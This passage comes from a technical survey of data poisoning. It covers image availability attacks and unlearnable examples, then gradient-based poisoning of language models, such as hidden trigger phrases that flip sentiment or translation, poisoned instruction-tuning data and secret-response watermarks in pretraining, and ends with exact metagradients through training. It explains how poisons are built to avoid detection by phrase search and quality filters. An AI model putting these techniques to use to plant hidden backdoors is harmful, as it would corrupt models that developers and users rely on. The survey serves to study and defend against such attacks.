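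This is a mixed second derivative, because the attacker differentiates the loss with respect to the weights and then with respect to the input. The term along $w$ points in the same direction as an adversarial perturbation, or in the opposite direction, and changes how strongly the poison shifts the weights. The term along $v$ has no counterpart in an adversarial example. In this model $v$ is a multiple of the target image, so if the poison has the label that the attacker wants for the target, this term adds a little of the target to the poison. Shafahi and colleagues did much the same by hand when they blended the target into their base images.

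An input that is useless for a test-time attack can still be useful for poisoning. In the line-fitting example, a model with slope 1 fits the point $(1,1)$ exactly, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is zero. But the mixed derivative is 1, so moving the point would change the trained slope.

### What the attacker can't check

Poisoning takes a lot of computation mostly because the attacker doesn't know which weights to use when computing the second derivative. The second derivative itself adds less, since automatic differentiation computes its product with $v$ efficiently. A conventional adversarial attack of 20 steps takes 20 forward and backward passes per image. Gradient matching takes 2,000 passes per poison and MetaPoison takes 5,760, and each of these passes takes more computation than one in a conventional attack.

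| | Adversarial example | Poison |
|---|---|---|
| Weights when the attacker computes the change | Those of the finished model, or of a surrogate | Those of a surrogate |
| What varies afterwards | Nothing, if the attacker has the model | Initial weights, data order, augmentation and often architecture |
| When the attacker picks the target | With the test input in hand | Before training |
| How to test the result | Run the model once | Train a new model |

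A targeted poisoner has to choose the photograph before training and start again to switch to another, whereas a backdoor attacker can decide after training which images will carry the trigger.

The difference in testing affects even the tools that the two attacks share. An adversarial attacker with access to the model can restart from several random perturbations and keep any result that fools it. Geiping and colleagues also used restarts, but they chose the result whose gradients matched best on the surrogate, which is only a proxy for success. Surrogate ensembles also have to cover more variation in poisoning, since they represent different random starts and stages of training as well as different architectures.

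### Why attacks transfer between models

An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one the attacker used to compute it. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) studied transfer for both adversarial examples and availability poisoning. It used the same projected gradient algorithm for both attacks and changed only the gradient, which for poisoning was computed by implicit differentiation.

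Their analysis uses a linear approximation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the attacker's objective on the victim's model and $\hat{g}$ the gradient on the surrogate. If the attacker may move the input a total distance of $\epsilon$, the best choice on the surrogate is to move along $\hat{g}$, and the victim's loss then rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \, \|g\| \, \cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. For the gradients $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ from the gradient-matching example, the cosine is 0.96, so the attack raises the victim's loss by 96% as much as it would if the attacker knew the victim's model. For adversarial examples, $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the altered input. For poisoning it is the metagradient of the loss on clean validation data.

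The formula suggests two measures, the size of the victim's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's. Demontis and colleagues add a third, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss changes when the attacker trains the surrogate on a different sample of data. If it changes a lot, the attacker may have found a weakness peculiar to that surrogate.

The researchers tested adversarial examples on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware, and poisoning on the same digits and on photographs of faces. For adversarial examples on digits, they trained the victim and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images. The poisoning experiments used only 500 clean training images and up to 125 poisons. For each learning algorithm, they compared a model kept simple by strong regularisation with a more complex one.

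Simpler victims had smaller gradients and generally resisted both attacks better than complex victims trained with the same algorithm. The best choice of surrogate, however, depended on the attack. Simple surrogates produced the most transferable adversarial examples on average, even with a fifth of the training data. For poisoning, the best surrogates were usually about as strongly regularised as the victim, because their gradients aligned better. Variability mattered less, and for SVM surrogates more of it even helped. (On the faces, simple and complex surrogates did about equally well, possibly because there were only 300 training images.)

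Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to fool at test time on the digits, but poisoning hardly affected them. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the test-time attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Poisons made on simple linear models also had little effect on neural networks. Demontis and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model have enough capacity to fit a few odd training examples without changing their other predictions.

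These results provide little evidence about gradient-based poisoning of deep networks, because the poisoning tests used neural networks as victims but never as surrogates. Demontis and colleagues considered efficient availability attacks on neural networks an open problem. Alignment is also hard to use in a real attack, since measuring it requires the victim's gradient.

### Adversarial examples as training data

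One answer to that open problem left out the derivative of training altogether. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, trained a surrogate on clean data, fixed its weights at $\theta^*$, and altered the training images to raise its loss on them:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \sum_i L(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; \theta^*)$$

These are ordinary adversarial examples, made with 250 projected gradient steps. The attacker releases them with their original labels, and the victim trains a new network on them from scratch. In the main experiments the attacker altered every training image, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The poisoner might be a social media company that wants to make its users' pictures useless to anyone who scrapes them, rather than the usual intruder in someone else's dataset.

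With a ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim, the altered training data had the following effect on CIFAR-10:

| Change to the training images | Victim's accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| Gradient matching, adapted to lower general accuracy | 53.67% |
| Error-minimising noise (described below) | 19.85% |
| Adversarial examples | 6.25% |

The same poisoned images also lowered the accuracy of four other architectures, including a VGG19, to between 6% and 11%. Random guessing would give 10%. Knowing the architecture seems to matter less for a poisoner who controls all the data than for a targeted attacker who can alter only a small part of it.

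Fowl and colleagues also tried a class-targeted version, in which the attacker picks a wrong class for each true class and pushes all images of the true class towards it, rather than raising the loss in any direction. On ImageNet, the untargeted version reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, and the class-targeted version reduced it to 1.45%. Their explanation is that, with 1,000 classes, the untargeted attack pushes images towards a small number of classes, so the changes don't help the victim's model tell classes apart and it can learn to ignore them. The untargeted version's results also depended on its random starting point, and the reported figures come from one of the more effective poisoned datasets.

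### The part played by the labels

In the CIFAR-10 test, the poisoned ResNet-18 reached 99.99% accuracy on the altered training images but only 6.16% on their originals.

In the class-targeted attack on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered pictures of frogs until the surrogate classified them as trucks, but kept the label "frog". The changes contain patterns that networks use to recognise trucks, so the victim learned to associate those patterns with "frog" and labelled clean pictures of trucks as frogs. Fowl and colleagues found that the victim's misclassifications closely followed the attacker's assignment of classes.

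A linear model shows how a gradient at fixed weights can predict this. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the clean model has weights $s$, each of them $1$ or $-1$. It classifies an image by the sign of $s^\top x$. The adversarial perturbation within a bound of $\epsilon$ is $\delta = -\epsilon\, y\, s$. Now consider a victim with the opposite weights, $-s$. On $n$ pixels, its score for the poisoned image, multiplied by the label, is

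$$y\,(-s)^\top (x + \delta) = \epsilon n - y\, s^\top x$$

This is positive exactly when the perturbation fools the clean model, and a positive value means that the victim fits the label. So if all the adversarial examples fool the clean model, a victim can fit the whole poisoned training set by learning the clean model's weights with the signs reversed. It will then misclassify every clean image that the clean model classifies correctly. Deep networks are more complex, but the example is consistent with accuracy below chance.

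If the damage comes from the labels, changing them should repair much of it. Fowl and colleagues gave each poisoned image the label that the surrogate assigned to it, so a frog altered to resemble a truck was labelled as a truck. Relabelling raised accuracy from 6.25% to 78.98%. As a control, they used the same CIFAR-10 surrogate to label photographs of house numbers and trained on those. This gave only 30.19% accuracy, so the surrogate's labels alone don't explain the recovery, and the altered images must contain useful features of the wrong classes. A victim can't easily use this repair because it requires the attacker's surrogate or a similar model trained on clean data.

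The choice of surrogate matters for the same reason. When Fowl and colleagues used a surrogate trained to resist adversarial examples, the victim still reached 81.79% accuracy. Such a surrogate relies on different features, and perturbing those features within the same bound misled an ordinary victim much less.

### Noise that lowers the loss

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) had moved the pixels the opposite way a few months earlier, adding error-minimising noise that makes each training image easier to classify correctly. The reasoning was that an image with almost no loss produces almost no gradient, so the victim model learns nothing from it.

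The method starts with an untrained surrogate, trains it on the perturbed images for a few steps, adjusts the noise with projected gradient steps that lower the loss, and repeats until the surrogate makes hardly any errors. The paper describes this as a bilevel problem, but both levels minimise the same loss, so the method can alternate between updating the weights and the noise without differentiating through training. With noise on every CIFAR-10 training image, a ResNet-18's test accuracy fell from about 95% to 19.93%. Adding the same noise pattern to every image of a class lowered it further, to 16.42%.

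Huang, Ma and colleagues had also tried adversarial examples as poisons and concluded that they didn't work when each image had its own perturbation. They used 20 gradient steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a paper on making data unlearnable with linear classifiers alone, attributes the different outcomes to the number of steps. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Fowl and colleagues still lowered accuracy to 16.53% with 50 steps, so the effect would have to vanish almost entirely between 50 steps and 20. Some other difference in the set-ups may have contributed.

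### Are the perturbations shortcuts?

Oddly, raising the loss and lowering it both ruin training. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed one explanation for both. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data, such as grass in pictures of cows. If the perturbations contain a pattern for each class that is easier to learn than the real objects, the network will learn the pattern instead.

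To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone, giving each one the label of its image. The classifier fitted 100% of the labels for error-minimising noise and for class-targeted adversarial perturbations, and 91.5% for untargeted ones, but only 49.9% for clean CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations in the linear model above are also linearly separable, because they are $-\epsilon s$ for one class and $\epsilon s$ for the other.

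This could still have been a side effect, so Yu and colleagues made perturbations that were easy to separate and had no other relation to the images. They drew random points in a separate cluster for each class and turned them into faint patterns of coloured blocks, without using a model, a gradient or the training images. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with these patterns reached 13.54% accuracy, lower than with error-minimising noise. Generating the patterns took under three seconds, while the adversarial examples took more than an hour and error-minimising noise nearly as long.

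An easily separated pattern is therefore sufficient, but it isn't necessary. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) repeated the linear test on perturbations in which each pixel value depends on its neighbours according to a fixed rule. The linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of the labels, less than for clean images, yet these perturbations also reduced a network's accuracy to chance by the end of training. Convolutional layers respond readily to such local patterns, so the patterns may still be shortcuts for the network. But that explanation is harder to test without a simple measure of "easy to learn" that applies to every attack.

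The shortcut explanation also hides a difference between the attacks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on poisoned data, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. If a network had learned only meaningless patterns, its features should be of little use. For comparison, the features of a network with random weights gave 35.97% accuracy:

| Poisons the network had trained on | Best accuracy after retraining the last layer |
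|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 69.99% |
| Error-minimising noise, different for each image | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising noise, the same for each class | 34.09% |

The network trained on adversarial examples had learned real features with the wrong labels, which agrees with the relabelling experiment. Error-minimising noise had mostly prevented the network from learning real features. This would also explain why only the adversarial examples drove accuracy clearly below chance. A network that has learned an arbitrary pattern will guess when the pattern is absent, but learning to label trucks as frogs makes it systematically wrong.

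*SoK* (2026), a survey, classifies perturbations by how they are made. It separates shortcuts, which it defines as perturbations made without gradients, from error-maximising and error-minimising perturbations. In Yu and colleagues' sense, perturbations made with gradients can be shortcuts too. Simple models fit poisoned images easily, which also gives the victim a warning sign that *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) uses to detect the poisoned images.

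### When a test-time gradient is enough

A targeted attacker can't replace the metagradient with a gradient at fixed weights, because the poisons affect the adversarial loss only through the weights. With the weights fixed, the gradient of that loss with respect to the poisons is zero. Feature collision avoids this problem, but it works well only if the victim keeps the feature extractor.

An availability attacker has a usable substitute in the loss on the training images themselves. These resemble the test images, so the features that fool a clean model on one will usually matter for the other. But the attacker also needs nearly all the data. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on mixtures of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and separately on the clean part alone:

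| Share of images poisoned | Clean part alone | With adversarial examples added | With error-minimising noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.3% | 85.2% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
| 20% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 94.1% |

Whether these attacks succeeded depends on their purpose. The poisoned images added little to what the victim could learn from the clean ones, which is what a data owner wants. But poisoning a fifth of the dataset lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point from the 94.7% reached with fully clean data, which is too little for someone trying to damage the model.

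Poisoning can be effective when it covers a large share of one class, even if that is a small share of the whole dataset. Huang, Ma and colleagues protected 50 people in a face recognition dataset of 10,575 people by perturbing all their training pictures. The trained model recognised clean pictures of those 50 people only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Class-targeted adversarial examples reduced the 16% to 8% in the same test. The protection by Huang, Ma and colleagues was incomplete, though, because the model's features still worked well for judging whether two photographs of protected people showed the same person. The model had learned to compare faces from everyone else's pictures.

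These methods still could not succeed with a small budget spread over all the classes, and here differentiating through training seems to be worth the computation. Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients through the whole training run and lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 78% by altering 2.5% of the training images.

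## 2020 to 2025: poisoned text for language models

The image attacks above depend on changing pixels by small amounts, but text has no equivalent of a small change. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, and the rest of the network is differentiable. An attacker can therefore compute how the adversarial loss would change if an embedding moved slightly. However, the moved embedding almost certainly doesn't belong to any token, so no text would produce it.

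Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token's embedding is $(1, 0)$, and the gradient of the adversarial loss there is $(2, -1)$. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves the embedding to $(0.8, 0.1)$. If the other tokens lie at $(1, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, the original token is still the nearest to the new point, so rounding to the nearest token undoes the step.

Perturbation bounds don't carry over to text either. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) points out that inserting the word "not" is a one-token change that can reverse a sentence's meaning.

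### Searching for replacement tokens

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used the gradient to rank whole tokens as replacements. Their attack turns a phrase of the attacker's choice, such as a film title, into a trigger. A sentiment classifier trained on the poisons should label as positive any review that mentions the film. Ordinary users write the phrase themselves, so the attacker doesn't need to alter test inputs, which most backdoor attacks require. The poisons must not contain any token from the trigger phrase, so that a victim who notices the errors can't find the poisons by searching the training data for the phrase.

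The attack approximates the bilevel problem in the same way as MetaPoison, but unrolls only one training step, which moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The attacker evaluates the adversarial loss at $\theta'$ on a set of sentences that contain the trigger phrase, paired with the outputs that the attacker wants. Backpropagating through the training step gives a gradient for $e_i$, the embedding of the poison's $i$th token:

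$$\nabla_{e_i} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta') = -\alpha \, M_i^\top \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta'), \qquad M_i = \frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial e_i}$$

This is the same mixed second derivative as for images, with an embedding in place of the pixels. To first order, replacing the token with another whose embedding is $e'$ changes the adversarial loss by

$$(e' - e_i)^\top \, \nabla_{e_i} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta')$$

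The attacker can compute this score for the whole vocabulary with one inner product per token. In the two-number example, the predicted changes are $-1$ for the token at $(1, 1)$, $-3$ for the one at $(0, 1)$ and $-4$ for the one at $(-1, 0)$. The token with the best score is also the farthest from the current token, where a linear approximation is least reliable. Wallace and colleagues therefore take the 50 tokens with the best scores at each position, try each one in the poison, and measure the adversarial loss after the simulated training step. They keep the token that gives the lowest loss.

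Each poison starts as one of the attacker's own sentences, which contains the trigger phrase and has the label the attacker wants. The search then replaces tokens until none of the phrase is left. To make the poisons work on models the attacker hasn't seen, Wallace and colleagues average the gradient over different random batches and an ensemble of clean models. They train these models with different random seeds and stop them at different epochs, much like the staggered surrogates in MetaPoison.

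The replacement score came from attacks on trained models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) built on the earlier HotFlip method to find a short string of tokens that misleads a model when placed before any input. They used the same formula, but with the weights fixed and an ordinary gradient averaged over a batch of inputs. Three added words lowered a sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. With GPT-2, an early language model, the same search found a prompt that steered its output. They also tried projected gradient descent, but ranking tokens by the linear approximation converged faster.

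An attacker who searches for a trigger at test time has to use whatever string works. That string is usually ungrammatical, and someone then has to add it to the input. A poisoner can instead choose a natural phrase in advance, but needs access to the training data.

### What hiding the trigger costs

Wallace and colleagues tested their poisons on three tasks and compared them with poisons that left the trigger phrase in place:

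| Task | Training examples | Trigger phrase visible in the poisons | Trigger phrase absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label negative reviews of a film as positive | 67,439 | 100% success with 50 poisons | 49% with 50 poisons |
| Write negatively about the iPhone | About 50,000 | No effect below 50 poisons | Nearly 20% of outputs negative with 150 poisons |
| Translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" | 160,239 | 100% success with more than 30 poisons | Over 40% with 150 poisons |

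For the sentiment test, the victim fine-tuned RoBERTa, a public pretrained language model, on extracts from film reviews. Wallace and colleagues measured success on 100 negative sentences containing the trigger. Besides the film title, they tried the name of a conference and an insulting phrase about an actor. With the trigger visible, 50 poisons were enough for 100% success with all three phrases, but the hidden version's success varied by phrase. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at worst.

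Fifty poisons are only 0.07% of the training examples, but most of those examples are fragments of sentences. The dataset has about 6,900 whole sentences, and fifty poisons equal about 0.7% of that number.

Controlling generated text proved harder than controlling a classifier's label. In the text-generation test, the victim took a model pretrained on Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned it on Reddit comments, and the researchers judged 100 of its continuations by hand. Translation was the most difficult task, so they relaxed the rule on which words the poisons could contain, allowing "coffee" but not "iced" or "hot". They also reached 150 poisons partly by repeating some.

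The poisons with a visible trigger required no gradients, since the researchers inserted their own sentences into the training data. These poisons worked better than the optimised ones on all three tasks. Using the gradient search therefore conceals the poison but makes it somewhat less effective.

A search for the trigger phrase wouldn't find the poisons, but a careful reader probably would. Many aren't fluent English, and some read as negative reviews but are labeled positive, so the attack isn't clean-label.

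Only the translation model was trained from scratch, although Wallace and colleagues describe all their victims as trained from scratch with parameters unknown to the attacker. The other two started from pretrained weights. The sentiment model started from RoBERTa, which an attacker can download, so its only unknown parts were the new output layer, the order of the data and the resulting changes during fine-tuning. The tests varied the random seed but not the architecture.

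The researchers also checked whether the attack was a form of feature collision. In a plot of the sentiment model's features before poisoning, many poisons lay farther from the trigger sentences than ordinary training examples did. Feature collision therefore can't fully explain the attack. This agrees with the plots of MetaPoison's fine-tuning attack.

### Ranking existing examples

By 2023 the models of interest had become too large for this approach. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) considered second-order gradients intractable for models with more than 10 billion parameters. They studied instruction tuning, in which a developer fine-tunes a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions, often using examples submitted by outsiders. Their attacker also wanted a phrase to make the model's judgements positive, but on tasks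 that were not in the training data. The attacker ranked existing sentences that mentioned the phrase and submitted the highest-ranked ones, rather than optimising text.

The ranking comes from a linear model that counts phrases. Let $x_j$ be the number of times that phrase $j$ occurs in the input and $w_j$ its weight, so that the predicted probability of a positive label is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$ with $s = \sum_j w_j x_j$. For an example labelled positive, the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight $w_T$ is

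$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1 + e^{s}}$$

A training step raises $w_T$ in proportion to the size of this gradient. A sentence that mentions the trigger once and has a score of $s = 2$ gives a gradient of size 0.12. One that mentions it twice and has a score of $-2$ gives 1.76, about 15 times as much. The best poisons for the linear model therefore repeat the trigger and have negative scores despite their positive label.

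Wan and colleagues applied these two criteria to language models without computing a gradient. They scored each candidate by counting how often the trigger occurs and subtracting the probability that a surrogate language model gives to a positive label, with both numbers first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their reasoning resembles that of Souri and colleagues, who chose to poison the images with the largest training gradients. For clean-label poisons, the attacker ranks only truly positive sentences, so the ranking tends to select barely positive ones.

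The poisoned models were versions of Tk-Instruct, an open instruction-tuned model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained on ten tasks with about 500 examples each, so 100 poisons made up roughly 2% of the data. The researchers then tested them on negative inputs mentioning the trigger, drawn from thirteen other tasks. With 100 wrongly labelled poisons, the model gave a positive label to 92.8% of these inputs. With correctly labelled poisons, the rate was 55.6% for 100 poisons and 77.6% for 400.

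The ranking's contribution is less clear. Wan and colleagues found that 100 wrongly labelled poisons chosen at random worked better than the ranked ones on sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but much worse on detecting toxic comments (37.7% against 70.7%). The two figures for ranked poisons average about 70% over the thirteen tasks, well below 92.8%, so the comparison presumably comes from a different model or training run.

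The effect of model size depended on the attacker's goal. In the sentiment attack, the model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as the one with 770 million. The error rate rose little further at 11 billion because it was already close to 100%. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a new concern for a field that keeps building larger models.

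But Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared, and the largest model was the most robust against this attack. Its scores dropped by an average of 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. They explain the first result by saying that larger models learn more from each example and transfer it more readily to other tasks, but this doesn't explain the second. Both results come from 2022 models fine-tuned on small datasets, so they provide little evidence about later models.

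### Relaxing the choice of token

Guo and colleagues found another way to use gradients on text, again for attacks on finished models. They replace the token at each position with a set of weights over the vocabulary, and feed the model the weighted average of the embeddings. In the two-number example, a weight of 0.9 on the token at $(1, 0)$ and 0.1 on the token at $(-1, 0)$ gives the embedding $(0.8, 0)$. No token has that embedding, but the network can still process it, and the attacker can adjust the weights by gradient descent.

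The difficulty is that a good mixture may not contain any good token. Guo and colleagues therefore keep a matrix of adjustable numbers $\Psi$ and draw the weight on token $j$ at position $i$ at random:

$$\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Psi_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Psi_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is random noise and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature nearly all of the weight falls on one token, so the attacker ends up optimising something close to real text. This is called the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, after the distribution of the noise. When the optimisation ends, the attacker samples actual tokens from the distribution. On a news classification task, this reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, to 2.5%, whereas a leading word-replacement attack had reduced it to 10.6%.

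Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, combined this relaxation with gradient matching to poison pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. (*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) also matches gradients, but searches directly among embeddings and rounds to the nearest tokens at the end.)

### Proving that a model used a dataset

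In *Winter Soldier*, the poisoner is a dataset owner who wants to be able to show that someone has trained a model on the dataset. The owner draws a secret prompt and a secret response at random from the vocabulary and makes poisons that teach the model to answer the prompt with the response. Bouaziz and colleagues require that the secret never appear in the training data. Including the pair itself would be simpler, but a developer could stop the model from repeating passages of its training data.

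Let $q$ be the secret prompt, $r$ the secret response, and $z_1, \dots, z_P$ the poisons. The owner maximises

$$\cos\Big( \nabla_\theta \big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid q)\big], \; \sum_{k=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \big[-\log p_\theta(z_k)\big] \Big)$$

Training on the secret would produce the left-hand gradient, and ordinary pretraining on the poisons produces the right-hand one. This is the objective of Geiping and colleagues, with the secret replacing the mislabelled target image.

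Bouaziz and colleagues used models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For each secret they made 64 poisons of 256 tokens on a surrogate trained on clean text, and scattered copies of them through the victim's training data. The victims started from different random weights and trained on 5 billion tokens, or 10 billion for the largest. In the main experiments, poisons made up 0.003% of all tokens. Performance on standard benchmarks did not drop significantly.

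To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. If the model never trained on the dataset, a randomly chosen token from a vocabulary of 49,136 has a probability of 20/49,136, or about 1 in 2,457, of being there. For four secrets with one-token responses, the probability that all four tokens pass by chance is

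$$\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^4 \approx 3 \times 10^{-14}$$

This matches the lowest p-value, about $10^{-14}$, that Bouaziz and colleagues report for the 360-million-parameter model. The test is exact because the owner chose the tokens at random, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights or full output probabilities.

The p-value for the largest model was about $10^{-55}$. It was this small partly because the test used 20 tokens, in four responses of five tokens each. If only 5 of the 20 had passed, the p-value would still have been about $10^{-13}$. The p-value measures how certain the owner can be that the model trained on the dataset, but it isn't a good measure of how strongly the poisons changed the model.

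As in the experiments by Wallace and colleagues, the simplest method was the most effective. Inserting the secret itself taught it to the model more reliably than gradient matching did. A cruder way of hiding the secret, pairing single tokens from the prompt and the response in otherwise random text, reached a p-value of $10^{-4}$ at best with the 360-million-parameter model.

### Model size and the amount of poison

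Larger models seemed easier to poison. With five-token responses, the share of secret tokens among the top 20 predictions was 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. But the largest model had trained on twice as many tokens as the others, so at the same percentage of poisoned tokens it also saw twice as many of them. The share stayed the same when the victim used different clean text from the owner's, and when the victim later fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of clean text.

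Larger surrogates may also make better poisons. For a victim with 135 million parameters and four one-token secrets, poisons from the small, middle and large surrogates gave p-values of $8 \times 10^{-4}$, $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $3 \times 10^{-11}$. The test gives these values when one, two and three of the four tokens are in the top ten predictions. The trend is plausible, but each step is a difference of only one token.

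The poisons also worked to some extent on a victim with a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A 360-million-parameter model with Llama 3's tokenizer ranked 59% of the secret tokens in its top 20. The p-value is no longer exact in that case, because tokens drawn at random from one vocabulary aren't a random draw from another.

Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the data. They doubled the training data twice while halving the contamination rate each time:

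| Training tokens | Share poisoned | Secret tokens in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.003% | 25% |
| 10 billion | 0.0015% | 25% |
| 20 billion | 0.00075% | 20% |

The poisoned tokens come to 150,000 in each row, though the paper reports about 120,000. If the number needed stays constant, diluting the poisons in a larger training set would not protect the model. But the evidence for this is weak. The experiment used one secret with a five-token response, so 20% corresponds to a single token, which would pass by chance about once in 500 tests. It also stopped at 20 billion tokens, while developers now pretrain on trillions.

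Making the poisons requires a pretrained language model as a surrogate. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 preprint that the computation could prevent some dataset owners from using the method. The owner also has to add the poisons before publishing the dataset.

The text is also easy to recognise, because the objective has no term for fluency and the poisons are near gibberish. A public classifier of training-data quality marked every one as low quality. Such filtering may not stop every kind of poisoned text, however. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that selecting data by quality removes many harmful samples, but some poisoned samples survive and still affect the model.

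## 2025 to 2026: exact gradients through a whole training run

The successful attacks on deep networks described so far all avoid differentiating through a full training run. MetaPoison unrolls two training steps, gradient matching works with one set of trained weights, and Wan and colleagues only rank existing sentences. Memory was a large part of the problem, because backpropagation uses the intermediate results of every operation, and a training run contains a great many. According to Engstrom and colleagues, storing all these results would take terabytes even for a network trained on MNIST.

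Storing only the state after each training step takes far less space, because a program can redo the arithmetic inside a step when the backward pass reaches it. But even this record becomes too large in a long run. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, triples its size by keeping two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square.

### The backward recurrence

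As before, let $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z)$ be one training update, with $z$ now the data that the attacker can change, and let $\phi(s_T)$ be the quantity of interest after the last step, such as the loss on validation images. The backward pass tracks $a_t$, the gradient of $\phi$ with respect to the state at step $t$:

$$a_T = \frac{\partial \phi(s_T)}{\partial s_T}, \qquad a_t = a_{t+1} \, \frac{\partial h_t(s_t, z)}{\partial s_t}$$

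At each step it also collects the direct effect of the data on that update, and the total is the metagradient:

$$\nabla_z \phi = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} a_{t+1} \, \frac{\partial h_t(s_t, z)}{\partial z}$$

In the line-fitting example with a learning rate of 0.1, $\partial h_t/\partial s_t$ is 0.4 and $\partial h_t/\partial z$ is $-0.1$ at every step. Suppose training lasts three steps and $\phi$ is the final weight. Then $a_3 = 1$, $a_2 = 0.4$ and $a_1 = 0.16$, so the three contributions are $-0.1$, $-0.04$ and $-0.016$. Their sum is $-0.156$, the same value we got from the forward recursion for three steps.

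### Replaying training instead of storing it

The backward pass needs the states in reverse order, but training produces them forwards. REPLAY, the algorithm that Engstrom and colleagues introduced, saves a few states and recomputes the others by running parts of training again. For this to work, training must be deterministic. The program fixes the order of the data, the augmentation and every other random choice, so that restarting from a saved state reproduces the states that followed it. (Unlike the reversible learning of Maclaurin and colleagues, REPLAY doesn't require an optimiser whose updates can be undone.)

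Suppose training takes 1,024 steps. The program trains once and saves every 32nd state, which divides the run into 32 segments. It then returns to the start of the last segment and repeats those 32 steps, keeping every state. It backpropagates through the segment one step at a time, deletes the segment's states, and does the same for the segment before. It never holds more than about 64 states at once.

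With a smaller branching factor $k$, the program splits each segment into $k$ shorter ones, and splits those again, until a segment is short enough to store in full. For $T$ steps, this takes about $k \log_k T$ stored states and $1 + \log_k T$ training runs:

| Branching factor | Stored states | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 |
| 32 | 64 | 3 |
| 1,024 (every state) | 1,024 | 2 |

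By these formulas, a factor of 4 needs no more storage than a factor of 2 and only about half as many runs. The version with 32 segments is close to the checkpointing that Shaban and colleagues included in their 2018 comparison. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that recomputing values to save memory is a classical technique. They added the recursive version for training runs and evidence that it works on much larger models than before.

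The table shows only how often the program executes each training step, and differentiating the steps adds more work. An ordinary step includes a backward pass, and backpropagating through that pass takes two to three times as many operations as the pass itself. The implementation also needs higher numerical precision than ordinary training often uses, and it can't use the specialised software that makes ordinary training fast.

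Engstrom and colleagues report metagradients for models with up to 2 billion parameters, but those experiments didn't differentiate through the whole run. They selected training data by computing how the final loss would change if an example were weighted slightly more at one chosen step. For CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images, that was step 2,800 of 3,125. For Gemma-2B, a small language model, it was 150 steps before the end of fine-tuning. The backward pass could therefore stop after a few hundred steps. The poisoning experiment differentiated through a full run, but used a much smaller network.

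### When an exact gradient is no use

REPLAY solved the memory problem, but the gradients it computed for ordinary training were often infinite and generally unhelpful. Maclaurin and colleagues had run into similar trouble when tuning learning rates. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the unhelpful gradients to how erratically the trained model depends on its data.

They call a training procedure metasmooth if the metagradient changes slowly as the data change. To measure this, they choose a direction $v$ in which to alter the data and a small distance $h$, and train three models, on data $z$, $z + hv$ and $z + 2hv$. If $f$ is the resulting loss, the two successive slopes differ, per unit of distance, by

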